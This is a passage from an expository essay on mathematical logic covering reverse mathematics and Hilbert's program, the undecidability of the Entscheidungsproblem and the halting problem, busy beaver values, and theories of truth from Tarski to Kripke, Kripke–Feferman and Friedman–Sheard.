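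1. Assign intervals to strings again, but this time leave out the middle third at each stage. The string 0 gets the numbers from 0 to 1/3, and 1 gets those from 2/3 to 1. Intervals for different strings of the same length now have gaps between them.
2. Cover the gaps with the open middle thirds. For each string outside T, add an open interval slightly larger than the string's own, but not large enough to cross a gap.
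3. Any number from 0 to 1 that lies in no gap corresponds to an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Since T has no infinite path, some initial part of the sequence is outside T, and its interval covers the number. So these open intervals cover everything.
4. By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of them are enough. Let n be the length of the longest string used. Every string of length n must then begin with one of the chosen strings outside T, so it is outside T too. T has no strings of length n and is finite.

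RCA₀ can carry out both arguments, so over RCA₀ the theorem and the lemma are equivalent.

### Removing weak König's lemma from a proof

Weak König's lemma asserts that sets exist which no machine can compute. Three results from the 1970s show that it nevertheless proves nothing new about numbers, for statements of the form "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", where A is checkable. (Universal arithmetical statements are the special case in which no y is needed.)

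Charles Parsons showed that if RCA₀ proves such a statement, then PRA can define a function f and prove A(x, f(x)). In the simplest case, an induction gives a witness y for x = 0 and a way to compute a witness for x + 1 from a witness for x. Together these define f by primitive recursion, which PRA allows. The full proof also has to handle inductions that depend on one another.

Leo Harrington showed that WKL₀ is conservative over RCA₀ for all statements of the form "for every set X, F(X)", where F quantifies only over numbers. His proof starts from a statement that RCA₀ does not prove.

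1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, some countable structure satisfies RCA₀ and contains a set X for which F(X) is false.
2. Choose an infinite binary tree in the structure and add a path through it, along with everything computable from the path and the sets already there. Harrington showed how to choose the path so that the induction axiom remains true.
3. Repeat this until every infinite binary tree has a path, including the trees that appear along the way. The final structure satisfies WKL₀.
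4. The numbers are the same as before, and F(X) depends only on them and on X. So F(X) is still false, and WKL₀ does not prove the statement either.

Together these results give Friedman's theorem that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for statements "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)". Dirichlet's theorem on primes has this form, since it says that if a and m have no common factor, then for every n there is a prime above n that leaves the same remainder as a when divided by m. Textbooks often prove it with complex analysis. Simpson notes that WKL₀ can formalize contour integration, a central technique of complex analysis, so any theorem of this form proved this way can also be proved in PRA.

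### Simpson's claim and where it stops

Simpson concluded that a large part of mathematical practice is reducible to finitary reasoning, and called this a partial realization of Hilbert's program. WKL₀ proves that a continuous function on a closed rectangle has a maximum, that many differential equations have solutions near a starting point, and that every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal. Simpson and Douglas Brown found a stronger theory that also proves the open mapping theorem of functional analysis and is still conservative over PRA. The reduction applies to the consequences these theorems have for numbers, while the theorems themselves, which are about infinite objects, remain ideal statements in Hilbert's sense.

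The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem cannot be justified by finitary means. Let a machine list the theorems of PA by their code numbers n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on, without repetitions. The sums 2^(−n₀), 2^(−n₀) + 2^(−n₁), … increase but never exceed 2, so by the theorem they have a limit L. To determine whether m is on the list, we wait until the sum is less than 2^(−m) below L. If m has not appeared by then, it never will, since adding 2^(−m) would take the sum past L. So L encodes the set of all theorems of PA, which no machine can compute. The same argument works for any list a machine produces, and this is enough to derive ACA₀. Since ACA₀ contains PA, it proves Con(PRA), which PRA does not prove.

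The Paris–Harrington statement is further beyond the reach of finitary means. Call a finite set of numbers large if it has at least as many members as its smallest member, so that {3, 8, 20} is large and {4, 8, 20} is not. The statement is that for all k, c and m there is an N such that, however we colour the k-element subsets of {1, …, N} with c colours, some large subset with at least m members has all its k-element subsets in one colour. For given k, c, m and N, we can check this by going through all the colourings. Jeff Paris and Harrington proved in 1977 that PA does not prove the statement. ACA₀ does not prove it either, because ACA₀ is conservative over PA, as *Gauging the strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* notes.

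### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that however we colour the pairs of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. For example, we can take a sequence of distinct real numbers and colour the pair i < j red if the jth number is larger than the ith, and blue otherwise. The theorem then gives an infinite subsequence that always rises or always falls.

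Ramsey's theorem for triples is equivalent to ACA₀. David Seetapun proved that the theorem for pairs is weaker, which *The strength of the tree theorem for pairs in reverse mathematics* (2015) describes as the solution of a long-standing problem. WKL₀ does not prove the theorem for pairs, and Jiayi Liu showed in 2012 that the theorem for pairs does not imply weak König's lemma. Ramsey's theorem for pairs is therefore not equivalent to any of the five theories, so Simpson's results did not settle whether it was reducible to PRA.

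Patey and Yokoyama (2016), in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, proved that this theorem is finitistically reducible. Adding it to RCA₀ gives no new theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, A(x, y, z)". This form has one more quantifier than the reduction requires.

The method replaces infinite sets with finite ones, whose size it measures by ordinals. A finite set is ω-large if it has more members than its smallest member. It is ω²-large if, after we remove the smallest member m, the rest contains m successive ω-large blocks, and so on for ω³ and higher powers. Later work gave an explicit bound by showing that, however we colour the pairs of an ω^(300n)-large set red or blue, it has an ω^n-large subset with all its pairs in one colour. For each particular n, RCA₀ proves that every infinite set has ω^n-large finite subsets.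 In outline, a proof that uses an infinite one-coloured set to find some number can therefore use a sufficiently large finite set instead.

Logicians also wanted to know exactly what Ramsey's theorem for pairs implies about numbers. Jeffry Hirst had shown in 1987 that it implies the infinite pigeonhole principle. By this principle, if infinitely many objects are put into finitely many boxes, some box contains infinitely many of them. RCA₀ proves this for any fixed number of boxes, but not for all numbers of boxes at once. The principle is equivalent to a bounding axiom, which *Ramsey Theory and Bounding in Arithmetic* (2026) explains as follows. If each i below n has a witness, then some number bounds a witness for every such i. The natural proof is by induction on n, taking the larger of the old bound and the new witness at each step, but for the properties in question this induction involves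 too many quantifiers for RCA₀.

Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama showed in *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness* (2024) that Ramsey's theorem implies nothing more about numbers than the pigeonhole principle does, if one also assumes that descending sequences of ordinals below ε₀ are finite. Hank Yu-Shiang Hwang removed this assumption in 2026. According to Patey's *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem* (2026), Hwang's result covers every statement "for every set X, F(X)" in which F quantifies only over numbers. It settled a question that specialists still listed as open in June.

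The theorem for two colours implies the theorem for three, because we can first treat two of the colours as one, and the same argument works for any particular number. But the single statement that the theorem holds for *every* number of colours implies a stronger bounding axiom, which proves Con(PRA), so this statement is not reducible to PRA. Theodore Slaman and Yokoyama had determined its exact strength, and *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic* (2026) gives a simpler proof of their result.

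Patey's own paper extends the results to trees. If we colour all finite binary strings with finitely many colours, some copy of the full binary tree has only one colour. Patey proved that this, too, implies nothing more about numbers than the pigeonhole principle does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the proof of a core lemma, which Patey then rewrote. On 21 October 2026, Patey still listed as open the question of whether the same holds when we colour pairs of strings, one extending the other. The answer will not affect the reduction to PRA, because Le Houérou and Patey had already proved enough for that in *$\Pi^0_4$ conservation of a Carlson-Simpson lemma for 1-variable words* (2026).

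### Is the reduction itself finitary?

Harrington's proof uses infinite structures, so it cannot reassure anyone who doubts infinite sets. Simpson relies instead on a proof by Wilfried Sieg. Sieg used Gentzen's methods to give a primitive recursive procedure that turns a proof in WKL₀ into a proof in PRA, and PRA itself proves that the procedure works.

This still does not give Hilbert a finitary consistency proof, even for WKL₀. WKL₀ contains PRA, so by the second theorem PRA cannot prove that WKL₀ is consistent. It can prove only that if PRA is consistent, then so is WKL₀. Simpson gets the finitary proofs by transforming the original ones, not through a consistency proof as Hilbert had planned, and has to assume that PRA is consistent. I think this is a smaller loss than it seems, since anyone who reasons finitarily already relies on PRA.

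The finitary proofs can also be far too long to write out. Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in 2005 that no fixed number of nested exponentials limits how much a proof may grow when it is translated from RCA₀'s arithmetic into PRA. Removing weak König's lemma, by contrast, lengthens a proof at most polynomially. Leszek Kołodziejczyk, Tin Lok Wong and Yokoyama found the same bound for Ramsey's theorem for pairs, for a class of statements that includes the ones Simpson's reduction needs. So nearly all of the added length comes from removing quantifiers, as in Gentzen's elimination of cuts, and very little from removing infinite sets.

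When the PRA proof is too long to produce, a finitist has only a short proof in PRA that the long one exists. To accept the theorem on that basis, the finitist must assume that whatever PRA proves is true, which PRA does not prove about itself. The extreme lengths come from statements that logicians constructed for the purpose, and ordinary theorems may have much shorter proofs. Atle Selberg's elementary proof of Dirichlet's theorem, published in 1949, is of ordinary length.

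### Is PRA the right measure?

Kreisel reads "finitary" more widely, so that it reaches every ordinal below ε₀, and PA then takes the place of PRA. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem becomes reducible on this reading because ACA₀ is conservative over PA, but the Paris–Harrington statement is still not reducible. Simpson rejects such extensions. He holds that finitary reasoning matters because it has a clear physical meaning and all scientific thought depends on it, and that this is not true of Gentzen's ordinals.

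A stricter finitist might find PRA too strong, because it allows functions that grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. Much of Simpson's case would still hold. *On the Uniform Weak König's Lemma* (Kohlenbach 1999) notes that systems with weak König's lemma can develop substantial parts of mathematics and still be conservative over arithmetic weaker than PRA. The lemma is therefore harmless on several accounts of finitary reasoning, but the status of Bolzano–Weierstrass depends on the account.

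A contributor to a 1999 mailing-list exchange with Simpson, *Hilbert's program and RCF*, questioned the choice of base theory. A theorem that implies ACA₀ does so only together with RCA₀, so the result does not show that the theorem alone goes beyond PRA. Friedman pointed out in the same exchange that PRA proves the consistency of elementary algebra and geometry, in the form of Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers. But that theory cannot express the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which is about sequences. Anyone using the theorem also needs a theory of sequences, which would have to be much weaker than RCA₀ to avoid the conclusion that the theorem goes beyond PRA.

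## Why is there no general procedure for deciding logical validity?

Besides a proof of consistency, Hilbert's school wanted a mechanical procedure for settling logical questions. Hilbert and Ackermann's 1928 textbook posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), which asks for a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. A formula is valid if it is true whatever objects its variables range over and whatever its predicates mean. For example, "Every x either has F or lacks F" is valid. "If every x has some y with R(x, y), then some y has R(x, y) for every x" is not valid, because it is false when R(x, y) means that y is x's mother. Everyone has a mother, but nobody is everyone's mother.

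Church and Turing, who answered the question in 1936, asked instead whether a formula is provable from the rules of logic. The two versions are equivalent because only valid formulas are provable and, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid formula has a proof. A machine can therefore confirm that a formula is valid by listing all proofs until it reaches a proof of that formula. If the formula is not valid, the search never ends, and we can never tell from the search so far whether a proof is still to come.

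A general procedure for deciding validity would show whether a theorem follows from finitely many axioms, by testing the formula "if the axioms hold, then the theorem holds". It would also show whether the axioms are consistent, by testing the same formula with a contradiction in place of the theorem. In 1921, Heinrich Behmann of the Göttingen group compared such a method to the philosophers' stone and remarked that it would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*.

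### Procedures for special classes of formulas

Logicians did find procedures for some classes of formulas. Leopold Löwenheim's method covers formulas whose predicates each apply to a single object, such as "x is red" but not "x is taller than y". If a formula's only predicates are F and G, there are only four kinds of object: those with both, with F alone, with G alone and with neither. Objects of the same kind are interchangeable, so if the formula is false in any structure, it is false in one with at most four members. A machine can therefore decide whether the formula is valid by checking all structures up to that size.

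Formulas made up of universal quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free part are also easy to test for validity. If such a formula has n variables and is false in some structure, then some n objects in that structure violate it, and those objects alone form a structure in which it is false. Frank Ramsey studied the harder question of when such formulas are consistent, and proved his theorem about colourings as a lemma for that work.

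Both tests look for counterexamples among finite structures, but some invalid formulas have only infinite counterexamples. For example, the natural numbers satisfy three statements that no finite structure satisfies together: everything has something larger than it, nothing is larger than itself, and if a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then a is larger than c. The formula "these three statements are not all true" is therefore true in every finite structure but false in the natural numbers, so it is not valid.

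### What counts as a procedure?

Von Neumann suspected in the 1920s that no general procedure existed, but wrote that he had "no clue whatsoever" how anyone would prove it. Such a proof has to cover all procedures, including those nobody has thought of, so it requires a definition of "procedure". A positive answer would not have needed one, because describing a single working procedure would have been enough.

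Gödel's first theorem left open whether a general procedure for deciding logical validity exists. If a theory is complete, we can decide any sentence by listing proofs until the sentence or its negation appears. Incompleteness rules out this method, but some other method might still have determined whether a sentence is provable, refutable or neither.

Church's definition used the lambda calculus, a consistent part of his inconsistent 1932 system. Calculating in the lambda calculus means substituting expressions for variables. The number 2 is the operation of applying a function twice, and 3 is the operation of applying it three times. Multiplying them means applying a function three times, twice over, for six applications in all. Church proposed that the functions people can calculate by a fixed method are exactly the ones definable in the lambda calculus.

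Turing was twenty-three when he submitted his own answer, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He started from a person calculating on paper and compared this person to a machine with finitely many states and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. He justified the limit on states by the limits of human memory. The state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The following machine has two states, A and B, and starts in state A on a tape filled with 0s.

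| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move right, halt |

It halts after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape.

Turing outlined a proof that his machines compute the same functions as Church's definition. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions that any mechanical procedure can compute. It is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (Cooper, 2012) quotes Gödel's friend Hao Wang, who recalled that Gödel always credited Turing with the definition of computability. Wang thought Gödel had probably found Church's arguments inadequate. Turing's paper was more convincing because he argued from what a person can do while calculating. Agreement between several definitions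 is weaker evidence, since they could all omit the same kind of procedure.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any machine and any input, whether the machine eventually stops. A machine's table is a finite text, so we can code it as a number and give that number to another machine as input. Turing applied a diagonal argument to machines that print digits forever; textbooks now usually present the argument in terms of halting.

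1. Suppose a machine H solves the problem. Given the code p of a machine and an input n, H always stops with the correct answer.
2. Build a machine D that uses H as a component. Given p, D first applies H to find out whether the machine with code p halts on the input p. If it does, D enters an endless loop. If it does not, D halts.
3. Let d be the code of D, and run D on d. If D halts on d, then by its construction it loops. If D does not halt on d, then by its construction it halts.
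4. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

The problem is no easier if every machine starts on a blank tape, one filled with 0s. For any machine and input, we can build a second machine that writes the input on the blank tape and then runs the first machine on it.

### From machines to formulas

To transfer this result to logic, we write the run of a machine as a formula. For the two-state machine above, let A(t, x) mean that at moment t the machine is in state A and scanning square x, and let B(t, x) mean the same for state B. Further predicates express that square x holds a 1 at moment t, that one moment or square comes directly after another, and that the machine has halted. Let R be the conjunction of these statements:

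- Every moment has a next moment, every square has neighbours on both sides, and the usual laws of order hold.
- At some moment the machine is in state A and every square holds 0.
- If A(t, x) and square x holds 0 at moment t, then at the next moment x holds 1, all other squares are unchanged, and the machine is in state B on the square to the right of x. (The other three entries in the table give similar statements.)

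The formula "if R, then at some moment the machine has halted" is valid exactly when the machine halts. If the machine halts, we can follow its run step by step, from the start to the halt, in any structure that satisfies R. If it never halts, its actual run is a structure in which R is true and the machine has not halted at any moment. We can construct such a formula for every machine, so a procedure for deciding validity would also decide halting, which no procedure can do.

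Church published first, with a proof barely two pages long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's 1931 theorem would have been enough to prove the result, but nobody noticed until Martin Davis did in 1965. If a procedure could decide validity, it could also determine whether adding a given sentence to Robinson arithmetic produces a contradiction, because Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms. We could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each one that is consistent with what we already have. The result would be a complete and consistent formal theory containing Robinson arithmetic, which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem shows is impossible.

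### Incompleteness from the halting problem

Conversely, the undecidability of halting implies incompleteness. Let T be a consistent formal theory that contains Robinson arithmetic. If a machine halts, T can prove this by reproducing the run, so T never proves that a halting machine runs forever. Suppose that T also proved, of every machine that runs forever, that it does. Then we could decide whether a machine halts by running it one step at a time and, after each step, checking whether one more text is a proof in T that the machine never halts. Eventually, either the machine would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives essentially this argument.

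So some machine runs forever, but T does not prove that it does. If T is also 1-consistent, it does not prove that the machine halts either, so the sentence saying that the machine halts is undecided in T. There are infinitely many such machines, since otherwise we could add a finite list of the exceptions to the procedure and decide halting for every machine. This argument shows that unprovable sentences exist but, unlike Gödel's own proof, does not construct a particular one.

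The statement that a machine never halts is a universal arithmetical statement, because we can check for each number n whether the machine has halted after n steps. Conversely, every universal arithmetical statement is equivalent to one of this kind, since a machine can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a machine with 25 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

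### A machine that set theory cannot settle

A machine can also list all the proofs in the usual set theory, ZF, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by the second theorem ZF does not prove that it does. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It had 7,910 states and used a statement of Harvey Friedman's instead of a direct search for contradictions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, others had reduced the number to 432 by August 2025, and four more reductions followed between 11 and 21 October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the smallest machine now known, which has 215 states, and used Anthropic's Claude to write a machine-checked proof.

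Much of the reduction in states comes from replacing ZF with a shorter theory that is consistent if and only if ZF is. Elliot Glazer's 230-state machine, built two days before Reshetnikov's, searches a theory that appears to have only one axiom schema, as theHigherGeometer (2026) observed on Mastodon.

These machines limit what ZF can prove about the busy beaver function. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine with the symbols 0 and 1 that halts when started on a blank tape. No two-state machine that halts runs longer than the one above, so S(2) = 6. No machine can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped.

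If ZF proved the value of S(215), it could also prove, by calculation, that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never halts. So if ZF is consistent, it does not prove the value of S(215). The same is true of every larger n, so ZF can determine only finitely many values of the function, as Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*.

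The largest known value is S(5) = 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) = 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. Blanchard and colleagues, an online collaboration in which most members had no academic post, proved it in 2024 with the proof assistant Coq. Their proof examines 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13, typically by finding a set of configurations that the machine never leaves and that contains no halting configuration. The other 13 needed individual proofs. One falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

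The proof uses no methods beyond ZF. The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine S(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215, if ZF is consistent. Aaronson conjectures that the smallest such n is at most 20 for ZF and at most 10 for PA.

### The theory of computation

Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which reads the code of any other machine and carries out that machine's steps. Cooper credits it with anticipating the stored-program computer, which stores programs like any other data.

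The halting problem became the standard starting point for proving other problems undecidable. Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes, not on how it is written. Examples are "it outputs the sum of its two inputs" and "it outputs 0 for some input". In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure decides such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does.

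To prove this, suppose a procedure decides the property P. Suppose also that a program that never halts on any input lacks P (the other case is similar), and let q be a program that has P. For any machine M, write a program that first runs M on a blank tape and, if M halts, then runs q on the input. If M halts, the new program computes what q computes, so it has P. If M does not halt, the new program never halts on any input, so it lacks P. The procedure could therefore be used to decide whether M halts.

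Undecidable problems also turned up in ordinary mathematics. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone showed in the 1950s that no procedure decides, for every finitely described group, whether two expressions stand for the same element. Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no procedure decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert had asked for such a procedure in the tenth problem on his 1900 list.

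Logicians compare such problems by asking whether a procedure for one would yield a procedure for the other. By this measure validity and halting are equally hard, because the formula above turns a question about halting into one about validity, and a machine that searches for a proof of a formula does the reverse. The problem of whether a program halts on *every* input is harder, because even a machine that could look up the answer to any halting question could not solve it. Stating that a program halts on one input takes one quantifier ("there is a step at which it halts"), while stating that it always halts takes two ("for every input there is a step at which it halts"). Kleene and Emil Post found that each further alternation of quantifiers allows still harder problems. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed undecidable problems that are easier than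 the halting problem.

### What undecidability leaves open for particular programs

These theorems rule out a single procedure that is correct for all programs. They do not prevent anyone from settling a particular program, and the S(5) proof settled more than 181 million. Programmers can also avoid having to deal with arbitrary programs by writing a program together with a proof that it does what they want. If the proof system is sound, a checker that accepts only programs with such a proof never accepts a faulty one, but it does reject correct programs that come without a proof.

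Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers is easy to verify in this way. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with the smaller one, and the smaller one with the remainder after division. For example, 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The second number falls at every step, so the program halts on every input. In 1949 Turing suggested using ordinals for more complicated programs, much as Gentzen had used them for his reductions of proofs.

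Some programming languages accept only programs that halt. Coq, for example, rejects a recursive definition unless it can check that the recursion ends. If a machine can list such a language's programs for functions on the natural numbers, the language cannot express every computable function that is defined for all natural numbers. One function it misses takes n to the nth program's output on n, plus 1. This function is computable because every program in the list halts, but it differs from the nth program's function at n, so no program in the language computes it.

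## Can a language define its own truth?

Gödel found in 1930 that arithmetic can define provability but not truth. In 1933 Tarski published a proof that truth is undefinable, in a paper on what a definition of truth must achieve.

Tarski required that a definition of truth for a language imply, for every sentence A of that language,

T(A) ↔ A,

where T(A) means that the truth predicate T applies to the code of A. For example, the definition must imply that "2 + 2 = 5" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski called this requirement Convention T. It settles which sentences are true, because any two predicates that satisfy it agree on every sentence.

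### Tarski's theorem

Suppose T is a formula of arithmetic, and a consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves T(A) ↔ A for every arithmetical sentence A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬T(L).
2. By Tarski's requirement, the theory also proves T(L) ↔ L.
3. So it proves T(L) ↔ ¬T(L), which is a contradiction.

So no such formula exists. The argument also works without any theory, because if some formula T applied to exactly the true sentences, L would be true exactly when it was not true.

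L is the liar sentence. It is Gödel's sentence G with truth in place of provability. G leads to no contradiction because provability does not satisfy Tarski's requirement. If PA is consistent, G is true but PA does not prove it, so G ↔ □G is false. G is a sentence of arithmetic, but the theorem shows that arithmetic has no liar sentence. We get one only by adding T to the language as a new symbol. If we then add T(A) ↔ A as an axiom for every sentence A, including those that contain T, the theory becomes inconsistent.

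### The hierarchy of languages

Tarski concluded that we can define truth for a language only in a richer one, the metalanguage. For arithmetic, the definition starts from equations, which we can check by calculation, and works up to longer sentences. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, "not A" is true if A is not, and "for all x, F(x)" is true if F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all true. To turn these clauses into a single formula, we can define "A is true" as "A belongs to a set of sentences that obeys all the clauses". This formula quantifies over infinite sets, which is possible in the metalanguage but not in arithmetic.

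The metalanguage has a truth predicate for arithmetic, T₀. It also contains a sentence stating that T₀ does not apply to that very sentence. This sentence is true and creates no paradox, because T₀ applies only to sentences of arithmetic. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language with its own predicate, T₁, and so on without end.

Arithmetic contains a limited version of this hierarchy. A single formula of arithmetic can define truth for all sentences of the form "there is a y with F(y)", where F is checkable. The formula holds for such a sentence when some number passes the check. The liar sentence for this formula says that no number passes the check for the sentence itself. That is a statement about every number, so the formula does not cover it, and no contradiction follows. A second formula covers sentences with one more alternation of "there is" and "for all", a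 third covers the next level, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic falls under one of these partial truth definitions, which Artemov's selector also uses. Azriel Levy found similar definitions for set theory.

### Truth and the consistency of PA

Logicians can also add T to PA as an undefined symbol and give it axioms. The simplest choice is T(A) ↔ A for every sentence A without T. The resulting theory proves nothing new about numbers, even if we allow induction for formulas that contain T. Any proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so some partial truth definition covers all the sentences in them, and replacing T with that definition gives a proof in PA. Tarski considered such axioms too weak because they prove of each particular sentence that it or its negation is true, but don't prove the general statement that this holds for every sentence.

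The theory CT⁻ instead has Tarski's clauses as axioms, each of them a single statement about all sentences of arithmetic. CT is CT⁻ with induction for formulas that contain T. It proves that PA is consistent:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. For the induction axiom for a formula F, this follows from induction on "F(x) is true".
2. The rules of inference lead only from true sentences to true ones, by the clauses for the logical signs.
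3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in PA is true.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so no proof in PA ends with it.

This is the ordinary argument that PA is consistent because its axioms are true. PA cannot carry it out because it has no truth predicate that covers sentences of every complexity. CT can, but Gödel's second theorem also applies to CT, so CT does not prove its own consistency.

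Without induction for T, step 3 fails. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981 that CT⁻ is conservative over PA. Some structures that satisfy CT⁻ contain "infinite" numbers, and therefore "sentences" of infinite length. One of these is the disjunction 0 ≠ 0 or (0 ≠ 0 or (0 ≠ 0 or …)), with infinitely many parts. T may apply to it although every part is false. Induction for T would rule this out, but the clause for "or" does not, because it requires only that the first part or the remainder be true, and the remainder is another disjunction of the same kind.

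How little has to be added to CT⁻ before it proves something new about numbers? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), which its authors revised in November 2025, gives these results among others:

| Added to CT⁻ | Does it prove anything new about numbers? |
|---|---|
| Every induction axiom of PA is true | No |
| If some part of a disjunction is true, the disjunction is true | No |
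| If a disjunction is true, some part of it is true | Yes, including Con(PA) |
| Whatever follows from true sentences by propositional logic is true | Yes, including Con(PA) |

The disjunctions may have any finite number of parts. *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) also states the result in the first row. This result means that even a theory that proves all of PA's axioms true may not prove Con(PA), because it may be unable to show that long proofs preserve truth. Every natural addition studied so far that proves anything new about numbers also proves that all theorems of PA are true. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) takes up the same questions for set theory, where logicians knew much less about the theories weaker than CT.

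These results matter to deflationists, philosophers who hold that truth has no explanatory force of its own. Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that on such a view axioms for truth should be conservative, and CT is not. A deflationist can reply that CT⁻ is conservative, so the new theorems come from induction and not from truth. The third row of the table weakens this reply, because the principle that a true disjunction has a true part looks like a fact about truth and does not mention induction, yet it is enough to prove Con(PA). Kentaro Fujimoto used this result in 2022 to strengthen the argument against deflationism.

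### Kripke's construction

English has one word "true", not a separate word for each level of Tarski's hierarchy. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) gives an example from the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. But we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true.

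Kripke used a single predicate T that may be undefined for some sentences. He took the rules for combining undefined sentences from Kleene. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is undefined, and false only if both are false. "Not A" is undefined if A is. A universal statement is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined.

At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, T applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage and fails to apply to those that were false. Take these three sentences:

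- P: 2 + 2 = 4.
- Q: P is true.
- L: L is not true.

| Stage | Of these, T applies to | P | Q | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | P | true | true | undefined |
| 2 | P and Q | true | true | undefined |

For these three sentences, nothing changes after stage 2. L never gets a value, because it would need one at the stage before.

In the full language, "Q is true" becomes true at stage 2, "'Q is true' is true" at stage 3, and so on. The statement that every sentence in this series is true has no value at any finite stage. It becomes true at stage ω, where T combines the values from all the finite stages. The construction then continues through the ordinals, with stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

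Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because Kleene's rules assign a value only when filling the remaining gaps could not change it. Since the sentences form a set, the construction must eventually run out of new ones to decide. Kripke states that for arithmetic this happens at the first ordinal longer than every computable well-ordering. At this stage, called the first fixed point, every sentence A either has the same value as T(A) or is undefined along with it. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that every sentence is either true or false.

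Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a value at the first fixed point. In the case above, the statements by Dean and Nixon are grounded if the other things they said are grounded. "This sentence is true" is not grounded, but we can start the construction with T either applying or not applying to it, and the two starting points lead to different fixed points. The liar has no value at any fixed point, and Kripke called such sentences paradoxical.

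### The Kripke–Feferman and Friedman–Sheard axioms

Kripke defined his fixed points in set theory. To reason about such a predicate within arithmetic, we need axioms for it, and two natural ones are incompatible:

- Negation: "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- Iteration: "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

*Self-reference Upfront* (2020) gives the short argument. L is true if and only if "L is not true" is true. By the negation axiom, this holds if and only if "L is true" is not true. By the iteration axiom, that holds if and only if L is not true.

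The Kripke–Feferman theory (KF), which Feferman presented in lectures in 1979 and 1983, keeps iteration, while Friedman and Michael Sheard's 1987 theory (FS) keeps negation. Both extend PA with induction for formulas that contain T.

| | KF | FS |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | the negation axiom | the iteration axiom, but keeps two rules: if A is a theorem, so is T(A), and conversely |
| The liar and its negation | both true or neither true | exactly one is true, but FS does not settle which |
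| Levels of Tarski's hierarchy it can define | all those below ε₀ | the finite ones |
| Main cost | cannot consistently add the rule from A to T(A) | ω-inconsistent |

The drawback of KF is clearest if we add the axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, as in Kripke's construction. KF then proves that L is not true. Since L is equivalent to that statement, KF proves both L and that L is not true. Adding a rule for inferring T(A) from A would therefore produce a contradiction.

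Volker Halbach and Horsten removed this mismatch by using Kleene's logic for the whole theory, not only for sentences inside T. Their theory fits Kripke's construction but proves fewer theorems than KF, including fewer about numbers. Andrea Cantini's theory VF changes the evaluation rule instead. Under its rule, a sentence is true if it is true however we fill the gaps, so "L or not L" is true although neither part is. VF is much stronger than KF, but *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) points out that VF's axioms do not pick out exactly the fixed points that this rule produces, even over the ordinary natural numbers.

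### McGee's theorem

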